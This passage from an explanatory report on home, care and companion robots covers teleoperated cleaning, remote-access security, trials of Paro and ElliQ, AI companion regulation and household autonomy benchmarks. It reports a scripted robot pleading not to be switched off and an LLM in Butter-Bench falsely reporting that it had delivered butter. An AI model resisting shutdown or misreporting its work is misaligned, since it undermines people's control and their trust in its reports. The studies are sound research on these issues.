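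Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) summarises the magazine's test, which is the most detailed. The reporter booked without at first disclosing that they were a journalist. On the first visit the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. Such a failure would stop the robot even if its own hardware were working, much as a bomb-disposal robot stops when its radio link drops. The second visit went better, although the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. For beds and laundry, the robot copies the operator's movements. The reporter found the robots thorough but slow.

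The more chores a robot can do, the more kinds of problems it can cause in a home, and the harder they are to list in advance. Some are minor, such as a tap left dripping, which a robot vacuum could not cause. Ken Goldberg, who studies robots at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that humanoids are heavy, can fall, and may thrash about and hit someone as they try to get up. He would not want one near a baby. Tau's rule that an adult must stay at home makes sense given these risks, but it removes much of the benefit of having a cleaner, whereas the owner of a robot vacuum can go out while it works.

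A remote operator may also have to enforce the customer's own limits. Suppose a customer doesn't want a cleaning robot to touch an antique table. This ban is harder to program than a no-go zone on a map, since the robot has to recognise the table from every side and treat wiping it as touching it. If the robot starts to wipe the table anyway, the operator has to notice and intervene.

Koch expects to phase out the operators around 2028 or 2029, and wants to reach 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027. If each cleaning took an hour and needed one operator, that would require 25 people working 40 hours a week without breaks. By November Tau had done only a couple of hundred cleanings and had changed its prices to $60 for a weekly visit by two robots or $100 for a single visit. Using two robots per visit would require either more operators or less attention to each robot. CBS News'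 *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that experts expect wider adoption to take years.

### Unauthorised access

A connection that lets an operator into a home robot could also let in an intruder. Fortune reported in a headline that one man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums. Manufacturers often connect all their robots through the same servers, so one mistake there can expose every home at once. As the Roomba pictures showed, a company's staff are a separate risk because they already have permission to see the data.

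An intruder who hacked a robot vacuum could drive it around or look through its camera, if it has one. The simplest protection is to leave out the camera and microphone, since bumpers, drop sensors and lidar are enough to clean a floor. ISO 13482 likewise puts removing a hazard before guarding against it. NEO needs cameras to find objects such as a cup, so 1X has to rely on guarding them. Because NEO can open the door to guests, an intruder who controlled its hands could also let in a burglar.

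Designers can reduce this risk by making the robot check every permission itself instead of relying on a server to do it. The owner's approval of a session should expire when the session ends. A warning light hardwired to turn on whenever someone connects would be harder to defeat than one controlled by software. Opening the front door could require pressing a button inside the house, even during an approved session.

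The same applies to limits on movement. 1X lists NEO's walking speed as 1.4 metres per second and its maximum running speed as 6.2, at which it would have about 20 times as much kinetic energy. If only ordinary software keeps it to a walk, anyone who controls that software could make it run. 1X says NEO's onboard computer handles safety-critical functions without relying heavily on the cloud, which would allow the robot to enforce its limits while disconnected. It would still need protection against false software updates, because 1X must be able to change the software to fix faults.

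People at home also need a way to shut out a remote operator without using the network, since an app is no help if someone else has taken over the account. An owner can pick up a robot vacuum and switch it off. NEO is too heavy for that and may be holding something when it loses power, so a switch that cuts the remote connection should leave it enough control to put the object down and stop safely.

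## Companion robots in care and therapy

Most companion robots are too small and weak to hurt anyone, so people rarely need to stop one to prevent an injury. Control depends more on who starts and directs the interaction and whether the user feels free to end it.

### Who starts and who directs

Paro is a robotic baby seal from Japan, used mainly with people who have dementia. Its sensors detect touch and sound. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a systematic review of care devices, describes how it moves its head, flippers and tail, coos and whistles, and displays happiness, anger or sleepiness according to a simple model of emotions. It can learn to respond to a name. Paro reacts when a resident strokes it but never suggests an activity or changes the subject. Staff often decide when to bring it and take it away, which can give them more control than the resident has.

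ElliQ, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, talks to older people who live alone. The Star's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024) describes a small screen beside a device the size of a table lamp, with a faceless head that swivels and lights up as it speaks. Unlike a voice assistant such as Alexa, it starts conversations. According to Origo's Hungarian report *Már a nyugdíjasokat is behálózta a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), ElliQ detects when the user enters the room in the morning, greets them, and asks how they slept and what they plan to do. It also stores what they tell it. Sandra Cota, a 79-year-old in the Bronx, says if she mentions a sore back, ElliQ asks about it later. A button on the base wakes or mutes ElliQ.

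ElliQ asked Cota about her back without her telling it to, but the question served goals set by people. Intuition Robotics designed ElliQ to form a bond with users, and New York State gives the robots away to reduce loneliness. ElliQ therefore has initiative but not goal-setting autonomy. The goals may not be Cota's own, though, and she has less say over them than over the topic of conversation.

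The third design comes from DREAM, a European research project on therapy for autistic children. The project used Nao, a small humanoid robot that played structured games with a child while therapists supervised.

| | Paro | ElliQ | DREAM's Nao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts | The user or a carer | The robot or the user | The robot, following a script |
| Who directs | The user, by touch and voice | The user and the robot together | The research team's script, with corrections by a therapist |
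| Who can interrupt | The user or a carer | The user, with a button or by voice | The supervising therapist |

### How DREAM's robot ran a therapy session

Billing, Belpaeme and colleagues (2020), in *The DREAM Dataset*, describe a therapy based on applied behaviour analysis, in which a child receives a reward for doing what the exercise asks. The children practised imitation, taking turns, and joint attention, which means looking where somebody else is looking. One round of a joint-attention exercise went like this:

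1. Nao looked at a picture on a touch screen in front of the child, pointed at it and said "look".
2. Three ordinary cameras and two depth cameras tracked the child's eyes, head and body 25 times a second, and software judged whether the child had looked at the picture.
3. A therapist sitting behind the child monitored this judgment and adjusted the robot's response if it was wrong.
4. Nao praised the child or suggested trying again.
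5. After three failed attempts, another therapist, seated beside the table, prompted the child.

Once a child had mastered the exercise, Nao pointed without speaking, and at the hardest level it only looked at the picture.

This is supervisory control, because Nao carried on unless the supervisor intervened. In DREAM's arrangement, a moment's distraction could let a mistake through, whereas it would only have delayed the game if the supervisor had to approve every response. For example, if a child glanced at the picture from the corner of an eye and the software missed it, Nao would tell the child to try again after a correct answer, which is a serious error in a therapy that teaches by reward. But waiting for approval could delay praise by several seconds, which also makes it a poor reward, so there is a good case for letting the robot respond without waiting.

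The trial ran at three places in Romania from March 2017 to August 2018. The researchers randomly assigned 70 children, aged three to six, to either the robot or a human partner who followed the same script. Nine did not continue after the first assessment, some because they were already too skilled, which left 30 children with the robot and 31 with a person. Each child was due to have eight interventions, with a standard autism assessment before and after. The full set of recordings covers 3,121 sessions and 306 hours, or about six minutes per session.

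The team published its clinical results in Science Robotics in 2025. Children improved about as much with the robot, Nao, as with a person, and were more engaged with the robot. A session with Nao still occupied two therapists, so the results are a weaker argument for using it than they would be if it saved therapists' time.

A robot could also be useful alongside a human therapist. In *Pivotal Response Treatment with and without robot-assistance for children with autism*, Van den Berk-Smeekens, de Korte and colleagues (2021) compared three groups with a total of 73 children. One group had a therapy that builds on the child's own motivation, another had the same therapy with a Nao robot, and the third had standard treatment. According to *Social Humanoid Robots for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders*, a review, the group with the robot improved most in social communication. Each group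 had about 25 children, so the result needs repeating, but it suggests that the robot is more useful working with a therapist than replacing one.

### What the trials of Paro found

Researchers have tested Paro more than most companion robots, usually in small trials. The meta-analysis *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* lists several of them. In Australia in 2013, nine people with dementia spent three afternoons a week with Paro for five weeks while nine others took part in a reading group. Quality of life and pleasure rose with Paro. In New Zealand the same year, 17 people had Paro sessions and 17 did crafts, watched films or played bingo. After 12 weeks, the researchers found no main effect on quality of life and only slight decreases in depression and loneliness. But residents touched and talked to Paro more than they did the home's dog.

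Such results depend heavily on the choice of comparison, because a resident who gets Paro also gets an hour of attention from whoever brings it. Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues (2023), in *PARO ROBOT INTERACTION DECREASES PAIN AND AGITATION SCORES IN HOSPITALIZED OLDER ADULTS*, therefore gave 45 hospital patients with dementia or delirium two one-hour visits with Paro and 42 others the same amount of time with a research assistant. The decrease reported in the title would be evidence for Paro's benefit only if it were larger than the decrease in the comparison group.

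In a 2017 trial, Wendy Moyle and colleagues gave some residents of 28 Australian care homes the robotic seal Paro, gave others a Paro with its robotic functions switched off, and left the rest with their usual care. The trial had 415 participants. Paro did better than usual care at improving mood and at reducing agitation, which observers rated from video. Its only advantage over the switched-off version was that residents looked at it and talked to it more. Much of the comfort may come from having something soft to hold, which requires no autonomy.

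*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* tested how often residents should use the robotic seal when no health professional leads the session. The researchers randomly assigned six facilities, with 85 participants, to one or three sessions a week for a month. Three sessions reduced the burden on caregivers by 3.29 points more than one session did (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 6.26). Three sessions also reduced the severity of residents' symptoms by 1.98 points more, but the interval ranged from 4.10 points more to 0.15 points less, so there could be no true difference. The researchers attribute this to the small sample. Since both groups used Paro, the trial cannot show whether it is better than no robot. The caregivers who scored the questionnaire would also have known how often residents used it, which could have biased their scores.

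Paro also doesn't suit everyone. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a review of technology in dementia care, describes a ten-week Paro programme in which residents with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation benefited more. The researchers recommended restricting Paro to people with low or moderate agitation, but care homes often buy it to calm their most agitated residents.

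### New York's 95%

New York's Office for the Aging has run the best-known ElliQ programme since 2022. The office reports a figure of 95%, but news reports differ on what it measures. West Hawaii Today's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024) says that 95% of users called the robots helpful in reducing loneliness and improving well-being. Fortune (2023) says that 95% of users reported less loneliness. The Altamont Enterprise's *State lauds use of ‘empathetic’ robots in care of elderly* says that the pilot reduced loneliness by 95%, and CBS News' *AI, robotic companions helping senior New Yorkers feel less lonely* gives a 95% reduction in loneliness and isolation.

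These are very different claims. Suppose 100 people rate their loneliness at 8 out of 10. After a year with ElliQ, 95 of them rate it at 7 and the other five still rate it at 8. Then 95% of users are less lonely, but average loneliness has fallen by only about 12%. The first two versions are much more plausible than a near-total cure.

Even on the modest reading, the figure is based on self-reports, with no control group. ICAA's *[ROBOPAL] ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023) describes data from the pilot, which had more than 800 participants, as unpublished. A control group is especially important because of how users are selected. WAMC (2023) reports that applicants answer questions such as how often they feel that no one really knows them well. People who apply for help at a lonely time will often feel somewhat better a year later anyway. Users may also overstate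 the benefit out of politeness because they received the robot for free.

The state also counts how often people use ElliQ. The average was 33.6 interactions a day in Fortune's report, 37 in WAMC's and 41 in Origo's. According to WAMC, more than half of the interactions were purely for companionship. These numbers show that people kept using the robot, whereas many gadgets are abandoned. They are weaker evidence that people benefited from it, particularly if they include conversations that ElliQ started.

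New York could get better evidence cheaply if it allocated the next robots by lottery and compared the loneliness of recipients with that of people still waiting. CBS News reports a waiting list of about 300 people. The programme costs about $700,000 a year for roughly 900 robots, or nearly $800 per robot.

### A robot that asks to stay on

An off-switch gives people control only if they are willing to press it. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* with 85 people, nearly all of them students. Each spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot was chatty, joked and talked about itself with half of them, and only did the task with the other half.

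The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. In half the cases Nao responded, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared. The plea was scripted, and a hidden experimenter was operating the robot from another room.

| | Left it on | Tried to switch it off | Average hesitation of those who tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot pleaded | 13 of 43 | 30 of 43 | 10.0 seconds |
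| Robot silent | 1 of 42 | 41 of 42 | 4.7 seconds |

Some of those who left the robot on felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, were afraid of doing something wrong, or pointed out that they had a choice.

The experiment gives only mixed evidence that attachment weakens control. A friendly conversation beforehand made no significant difference to whether people switched the robot off. Among those who switched it off despite its plea, people who had met the chatty robot hesitated for 6.2 seconds on average, and people who had met the businesslike robot for 14.4. Horstmann and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that an emotional outburst was confusing from a machine that had shown no emotion before. The chatty robot was more likeable, and people who liked it more felt more stressed afterwards, but this effect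 was small. Most of the reluctance to switch the robot off came from the plea itself, in people who had known the robot for ten minutes. The study cannot show how someone would react after two years with ElliQ.

The social pressure also has limits. Most people switched the robot off anyway, without being told to. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Christoph Bartneck's group in which an experimenter urged people to give a robot electric shocks. The participants showed compassion for the robot, but all of them went up to the maximum voltage. A nurse told to switch a robot off would probably do so. The robot's plea is more of a problem when the user is a lonely person at home, who has no such instruction.

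The button also caused trouble. A brief press makes Nao give a status report, and the robot shuts down only if someone holds the button down. Of the 71 people who tried to switch the robot off, 35 needed more than one attempt, and 11 needed the experimenter's help. A designer who wants to keep users in control should make the switch work the first time and leave out any speech that discourages its use. Leaving out such speech would also follow from the British principle against exploiting users through deceptive design.

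### When Moxie's maker closed

Users may also lose control when they want to keep a robot running and cannot. The Californian company Embodied sold a $799 talking robot called Moxie to help children aged about five to ten practise social and emotional skills. Moxie needed the company's servers to hold a conversation. In December 2024, Embodied announced that a funding round had fallen through and it was closing. It warned families that their robots would soon stop working, said it could not offer refunds, and sent parents a letter to help them explain the news to their children.

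Although these parents owned Moxie and could switch it off whenever they liked, they could not keep it running. The company's former technical staff later helped with a partial fix called OpenMoxie, software that lets an owner run a replacement server on a home computer. The robot had to be updated while the original servers were still running, and parents needed some technical confidence.

The same thing had happened to owners of Jibo, an earlier tabletop robot similar to ElliQ, when Jibo's servers shut down in 2019. Paro does not depend on a company's servers, so it can keep working if its manufacturer closes. Paro is less conversational than Jibo was, but its owner has more control over it in this respect.

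Bryson advises backing up a robot's memory off-site, but Moxie shows that the value of this depends on where the backup is kept. A backup held only on the manufacturer's servers preserves the memory if a child's robot falls down the stairs, but not if the manufacturer goes bankrupt. Manufacturers could instead give owners a copy of the data and build in a basic mode that works offline. They could also deposit the server software with a third party that would release it if the company closed. These measures cost money, so a company has to arrange them while it can still pay for them.

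### Should a companion robot speak first?

The argument for having ElliQ start conversations is that loneliness makes it hard for people to start them. Cota's daughter tells her to go out and make friends, but Cota says she would not know how to begin. A device that waits for a command is least useful to someone like her. Georgeann Krell, a 78-year-old whose husband died in 2025, told CBS News that she talks to ElliQ about her loss and that it asks her whether she needs a hug. A robot that speaks first can also remind people to take their medicine when they have forgotten and would not think to ask.

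The same example supports the worry about dependence. If ElliQ makes Cota's days comfortable enough, she may have less reason to look for friends, and a robot that is never busy or offended is easier company than a neighbour. It could just as well help her to practise conversation, or prompt her to phone her daughter. A study could test this by measuring whether users see and call other people more or less often after a year. New York's headline figures report only use of the robot. A company that counts more interactions as success has a reason to build a robot that is hard to ignore.

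Deception is a smaller problem for many ElliQ users than critics might expect. "You have to make sure you know she's a machine," Krell said. In WHYY's *To relieve loneliness, AI companion robots move in with seniors*, another user, Anthony Niemiec, says he sometimes looks at ElliQ and wonders why he is talking to it. Both enjoy the robot while knowing it is a machine, as Bryson and Prescott thought people could.

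This is harder to say of someone with dementia, who may take Paro for a live animal and forget any explanation within minutes. WAMC reports that New York does not give ElliQ to people with Alzheimer's disease or other dementias, which is sensible because ElliQ starts conversations and makes suggestions. Telling a resident that Paro is a robot offers little protection, so relatives and staff have to decide whether the seal comforts or upsets the resident. Paro's lack of initiative helps, because it cannot talk a confused person into anything.

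Designers could let other users choose how much initiative the robot takes. A mute button silences ElliQ, but a person may want a greeting at breakfast and no questions about their health when friends are visiting. Letting users set when the robot may speak first, and about what, would keep most of the benefit for people like Cota.

### What China's rules require

China has introduced rules that address the risk of emotional dependence on AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies published interim measures on human-like interactive AI services on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The measures took effect on 15 July. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says they respond to concerns about emotional dependence, manipulation and psychological harm, particularly among minors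 and older adults. Duball writes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that providers are liable if they do not comply.

Article 19 is the most relevant to control. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* summarises it as a duty to give users a convenient way to exit. The measures also set design requirements in Article 10 and prohibit certain services in Article 14. A draft from December 2025 would have made providers remind users that they were talking to a machine, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over if a user spoke of suicide. It would also have banned services that imitate an older user's relatives. The final measures may differ on these points.

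It is less clear whether the measures cover physical robots. The draft defined the services as those that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with the public, and it did not limit them to phones or computers. Tech Jacks Solutions, a commercial site and not an authority on Chinese law, says the final version covers only sustained emotional interaction and excludes customer-service bots and productivity tools. On that reading, a robot like ElliQ or Moxie would probably be covered if a company offered it in China, because its conversation is such a service even when a robot provides it. Paro probably would not be covered, since it imitates a seal and does not talk. A cleaning robot that chats while it works is a borderline case that regulators or courts would have to settle.

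If the measures do apply to robots, a convenient exit will need a different design from the one in an app. Closing a chat window ends the conversation until the user opens it again, but a user who tells ElliQ to be quiet still has it on the table, with sensors that can detect them coming in for breakfast. To let that user leave, the provider would have to stop the next morning's greeting as well as the current conversation, and prevent the robot from pleading with them to change their mind.

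## Testing whether a robot can work without help

A robot that people normally direct may be able to do some of its work alone. To find out how much, testers give it a task, stand back and count how often it succeeds. The result depends on what they accept as success, where they run the test, and what they do when the robot gets into trouble.

### Figure's trial in 30 homes

Figure, a Californian company, makes humanoid robots for factories and homes. On 17 September 2026 its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robot, Figure 03, to work in them "without any new training". The robot had to tidy away toys, fold towels and make beds. According to *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026), it weighs 61 kg, about twice as much as the 1X NEO.

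The Chinese report *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, by 腾讯科技, explains that Figure had already trained the robot's AI model, Helix 2.5, on all three chores elsewhere. Only the homes and the toys, towels and bedding were new to it, so the robot did not have to work out from an instruction what making a bed involves. The test still addresses a real problem, because a home robot that needed retraining for every bedroom would be hard to sell.

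The table takes its results from 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), which draws on Figure's technical blog, and its scoring rules from Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026).

| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the bed | Pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, with the fabric smooth | One minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 94 of 140 (67%) |
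| Fold towels | Four towels in the basket, each folded with its corners within an inch of each other | Three minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidy the living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | One minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) |

In total, the robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. It got no credit for partly finishing a chore, so leaving one toy on the floor counted as a failure. An attempt also failed if it ran over time or if a person had to intervene for safety.

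Figure fixed these rules in advance. For each chore, it used the same version of the software in all 30 homes. It set the test objects aside before the experiments, and an AI model, with human review, checked that none of these objects appeared in the data for the three chores. Infobae also describes the evaluation as blind, which normally means that the scorers did not know which model was controlling the robot. These rules are much stricter than those behind a typical demonstration video.

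Figure ran the same test with a comparison model. Helix 2.5 was trained first on Index, Figure's large collection of recordings of people doing everyday things, and then on data about the three chores. The comparison model had the same design and the same chore data but was not trained on Index. It completed 9% of its attempts according to most accounts, while Fox gives 8% and Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, gives 8.3%. These figures differ by at most one percentage point, which is small compared with the 47-point gap between the two models. This is good evidence that recordings of people helped the robot do these chores in new homes.

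The 56% result is weaker evidence that the robot is useful. Genbeta's *Brett Adcock, CEO de Figure AI y joven gurú de la IA* (2026) warns against reading it as the share of all housework the robot can do, since it comes from three chores that Figure picked. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that Figure itself says general humanoid robotics is not solved.

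Nobody outside the company has confirmed the numbers, which Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* describes as company figures without independent peer review. Figure chose the homes and objects, and the writer for 极客公园 thought the homes looked like 30 well-lit show homes. Adcock posted four hours of footage, which is only 34 seconds for each of 420 attempts, so unless Figure sped it up, it can show only a small part of the trial. An outside group could do a useful check fairly cheaply by choosing ten ordinary homes, bringing its own towels and doing its own counting.

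Two competitors criticised the results, according to 极客公园. Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, said that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation, the ability to apply a skill in new places. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid systems, cited the numbers as proof that Figure's method, learning by imitation, does not generalise. His argument assumes that a robot generalises only if it works in a new place every time. But the robot succeeded at least once in all 30 homes, so it plainly carried something over from its training. Zhao's objection is stronger, because an owner who goes out while the robot works also has to care about the other 183 attempts.

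Figure expects more data to close the gap. It trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, the largest with eight times as much as the smallest, and their error in predicting the next movement fell steadily. Figure forecast the largest model's error from the smaller models' results and missed by only 0.54% of the range. But owners care about finished chores, not prediction error. The comparison on chores has only two points, 9% without Index and 56% with it, which are too few to show where the gains level off.

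### Butter-Bench and its human baseline

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, could direct a robot in a home. The researchers work at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in practical jobs. They tested the kind of decisions that Figure's robot did not have to make, such as which chore to do, whom to ask and when a conversation was over.

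Many robot makers use a language model to plan and a second model to turn the plan into joint movements. Butter-Bench tests only the planner, by using a robot so simple that it hardly needs the second model. The robot has wheels, a camera and lidar but no arms, and is built on an iRobot base. The language model receives a photo or map, chooses an action such as driving forward or sending a message, receives the result and chooses again.

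The robot's job is to deliver butter. In *LLM robots can't pass butter*, Andon Labs split this job into five parts to measure separate abilities. Three people also steered the robot, using a web page with the same tools the models had, and did not know the tasks or the layout beforehand. Each of the six models tried each part five times, and then the whole delivery five times. The averages in the table come from the scores that Sharrock and colleagues list for each model.

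| Task | Average of six models | Best model on this task | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Pick out the bag likely to contain butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 20% | 60% | 100% |
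| Make the whole delivery | 27% | 40% | 100% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score, 40%, while people averaged 95%. These scores date from October 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the gap may well be smaller now.

In the human baseline, people succeeded with the same camera and wheels, so the robot's body was good enough for the job. Most of the models' failures must therefore have come from their decisions or from an interface that suited them badly. The interface is an unlikely cause because Andon Labs designed it for the models. A similar baseline would help interpret Figure's trial. If a skilled person operating Figure 03 remotely could fold four towels within the time limit only 70% of the time, much of the robot's trouble with towels would come from its hands and cameras, and better software would not fix it.

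Several failures had more to do with people than with navigation. Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter and drove back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. No model detected that the recipient had left the place marked on the map. Tests of physical skills such as towel-folding would not reveal these mistakes.

The success rates can also overstate a model's ability. Claude Opus 4.1 completed the staged route in 60% of its runs, but Sharrock and colleagues attribute this to luck. The models kept choosing targets in a straight line through the walls, and after several failed attempts the robot sometimes drifted around the corner.

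The small number of runs is another problem. Each model had 30, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40% is 12 successes and Claude Opus 4.1's 37% is 11. Sharrock and colleagues also conclude that special training for robots does not help, partly because Google's robotics version of Gemini scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that difference is four runs and could easily be chance.

### Why independence needs a task and a place

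It would be a mistake to conclude from 56% and 40% that Figure's robot is more autonomous than the one that carries butter. In the 2000s a working group hosted by America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed a framework for such comparisons, called Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). It describes a robot on three axes:

- **Human independence** is how little the robot needs people. Measures include how often and for how long an operator has to help, and how much work and skill this takes.
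- **Mission complexity** is how hard the task is, for example how many subtasks it has and how much the robot must decide or coordinate with others.
- **Environmental complexity** is how hard the setting is, including the terrain, obstacles, weather and radio conditions.

A score for independence means little without the other two scores, because anyone can raise it by making the job easier. For example, a robot parked in an empty room needs no help. The table applies the three axes informally to robots described so far.

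| Robot | Human independence | Task | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | High; the owner starts it, empties it and frees it when it gets stuck | Cover a floor, with little harm from missed spots | Flat floor indoors |
| Lava regiment's supply robot | Drove 93% of the distance itself | Follow a given route at speeds set by an operator | A road scanned in advance, in a war zone |
| Figure 03 | Completed 56% of attempts with no safety intervention | Handle soft and loose objects in a chore it has practised | An unfamiliar home, with objects the company supplied |
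| Butter-Bench robot | Completed up to 40% of tasks, and could ask questions in the full delivery | Find, infer, wait and plan, without handling anything | A mapped indoor space |

The supply robot's 93% would have been a far greater achievement on a forest track that had not been scanned beforehand. If Figure repeated its trial with children and a dog in the room, 56% might be a better result than the first trial's, because the conditions would be harder.

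Testers do better to report the three ratings separately than to combine them into one number, because the result depends on how much weight each axis gets and there is no correct set of weights. Suppose a tester rates the vacuum 9 out of 10 for independence and 2 for each of the other axes, and rates Figure 03 5 for independence and 7 for each of the others. With equal weights, Figure 03 leads by 6.3 to 4.3. If independence counts for 80%, the vacuum leads by 7.6 to 5.4. Beer and colleagues also tie autonomy to a task and a place, but ALFUS is meant to measure both.

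### Small errors over many steps

As with the seven steps of laundry, small errors add up over a chore. If a robot completes each of $k$ independent steps with probability $p$, it completes the whole task with probability $p^k$. For ten steps at 95% each, that is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

To finish 99% of ten-step tasks, the robot would need 99.9% at every step.

Working backwards, the same formula converts Figure's results into success rates per object. Completing 62% of sets of four towels corresponds to about 89% per towel. Completing 40% of living rooms corresponds to about 94% per toy if each room had 14 toys. The robot may therefore have been most reliable per object at the chore with the lowest score.

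Zhao's own company, Sunday, reports that its robot folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%, compared with Figure's 62% success rate. 极客公园 warns that the figures are not directly comparable, because each of Sunday's trials was one garment and each of Figure's was four towels. But at 99.1% per garment, a robot would get four in a row right about 96% of the time, so the four-towel rule explains only a little of the gap. The rest could come from better software, or from easier garments and more familiar rooms. Each company also counted its own results.

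Steps are not independent, since a low bed or a dark room can spoil several of them at once. A robot that notices a mistake can also try again. Figure says that Helix 2.5 stepped back to adjust its stance and walked around beds to fix a fold. Suppose each step succeeds 95% of the time and the robot gets one retry whenever it notices a failure. If it notices every failure, it completes about 98% of ten-step tasks. If it notices only half of them, it completes about 77%.

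### How many trials are enough?

If all 420 attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Figure's 56% would run from about 52% to 61%. But Figure made about 14 attempts in each of 30 homes, and attempts in the same home share its furniture and light. If the correlation between attempts in one home were 0.1, an assumed value, the interval would widen to about 49% to 64%. Figure would learn more by adding ten homes than by repeating the chores in the homes it already had.

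For a robot that works unsupervised, the more important number is often the rate of serious failures, which should be so low that a test may produce none. A clean record does not prove that the rate is zero. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which that chance is 5%:

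$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be | For a daily chore, one failure every |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10 days |
| 300 | 1% | 100 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.7 years |

It takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts. If one trial fails, about 4,700 are needed. Even a failure rate of 0.1% may be too high for some kinds of failure. At that rate, 10,000 household robots each doing one chore a day would fail about ten times a day in total.

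The formula also applies to Figure's success in all 30 homes. Even if the homes had been a random sample, which they were not, the robot could still fail every attempt in up to about one in ten similar homes.

A company with hundreds of robots can run 3,000 trials, but making them varied enough is harder. If a robot makes 3,000 beds in the same room, that is little evidence of how it will do in another. The company also has to start the count again if an update changes how the robot behaves, and robot software changes every few weeks. The officials in the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons have the same problems, and they must also account for an enemy who deliberately changes the conditions.

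Testers also have to decide which failures to count together. Figure's total counts a towel corner two inches out of place the same as someone having to stop the robot. An owner deciding whether to go out while the robot works would need a separate count of safety interventions. That count depends partly on the supervisor, because a nervous one will step in before anything has gone wrong and a relaxed one may step in too late. Counting every intervention as a failure also gives a company's staff a reason to hesitate before stopping the robot, so someone from outside the company should hold the stop button.

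### How a robot can learn when to ask

A robot does not have to succeed every time if it can tell when it is likely to fail. In Butter-Bench, Claude Opus 4.1 suspected the right bag, got lost while trying to look more closely, and gave up. Sharrock and colleagues counted this as a failure, although they accept that giving no answer is often better than giving an overconfident one.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed a method called KnowNo that decides when a robot should ask. A language model lists a few possible actions and gives each a score for how likely it is to be what the person wants. The difficulty is that such scores are often overconfident, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that the action is right 80% of the time. KnowNo therefore sets its threshold by looking at how the scores turned out in past cases. It works like this:

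1. Collect past cases in which people have marked the correct action.
2. Record the score that the model gave to the correct action in each case.
3. Choose a threshold low enough that the correct action nearly always scored at least that much.
4. In a new case, keep every action that reaches the threshold.
5. If exactly one action remains, do it. Otherwise, ask a person.

For example, suppose there are 19 past cases and the robot should keep the correct action at least 90% of the time. The lowest scores that the model gave to correct actions were 0.08, 0.21 and 0.30. The rule is to take the $k$-th lowest score, where

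$$k = \lfloor (19+1) \times 0.10 \rfloor = 2$$

so the threshold is 0.21.

A plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter, and the owner now says "put the bowl in the microwave". The scores change when the owner says "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" instead.

| Action | Score for "the bowl" | Score for "the plastic bowl" |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave the plastic bowl | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Microwave the metal bowl | 0.35 | 0.09 |
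| Microwave the mug | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Something else | 0.08 | 0.03 |

After the vague instruction, both bowls score above 0.21, so the robot asks which one to use. After the clear instruction, only the plastic bowl does, so the robot goes ahead without asking.

If the owner wants 95% instead, $k$ falls to 1 and the threshold to 0.08. The metal bowl, at 0.09, stays on the list even after the clear instruction, so the robot asks a question that will seem stupid. To be more reliable, the robot has to ask more questions, unless the model's scores improve.

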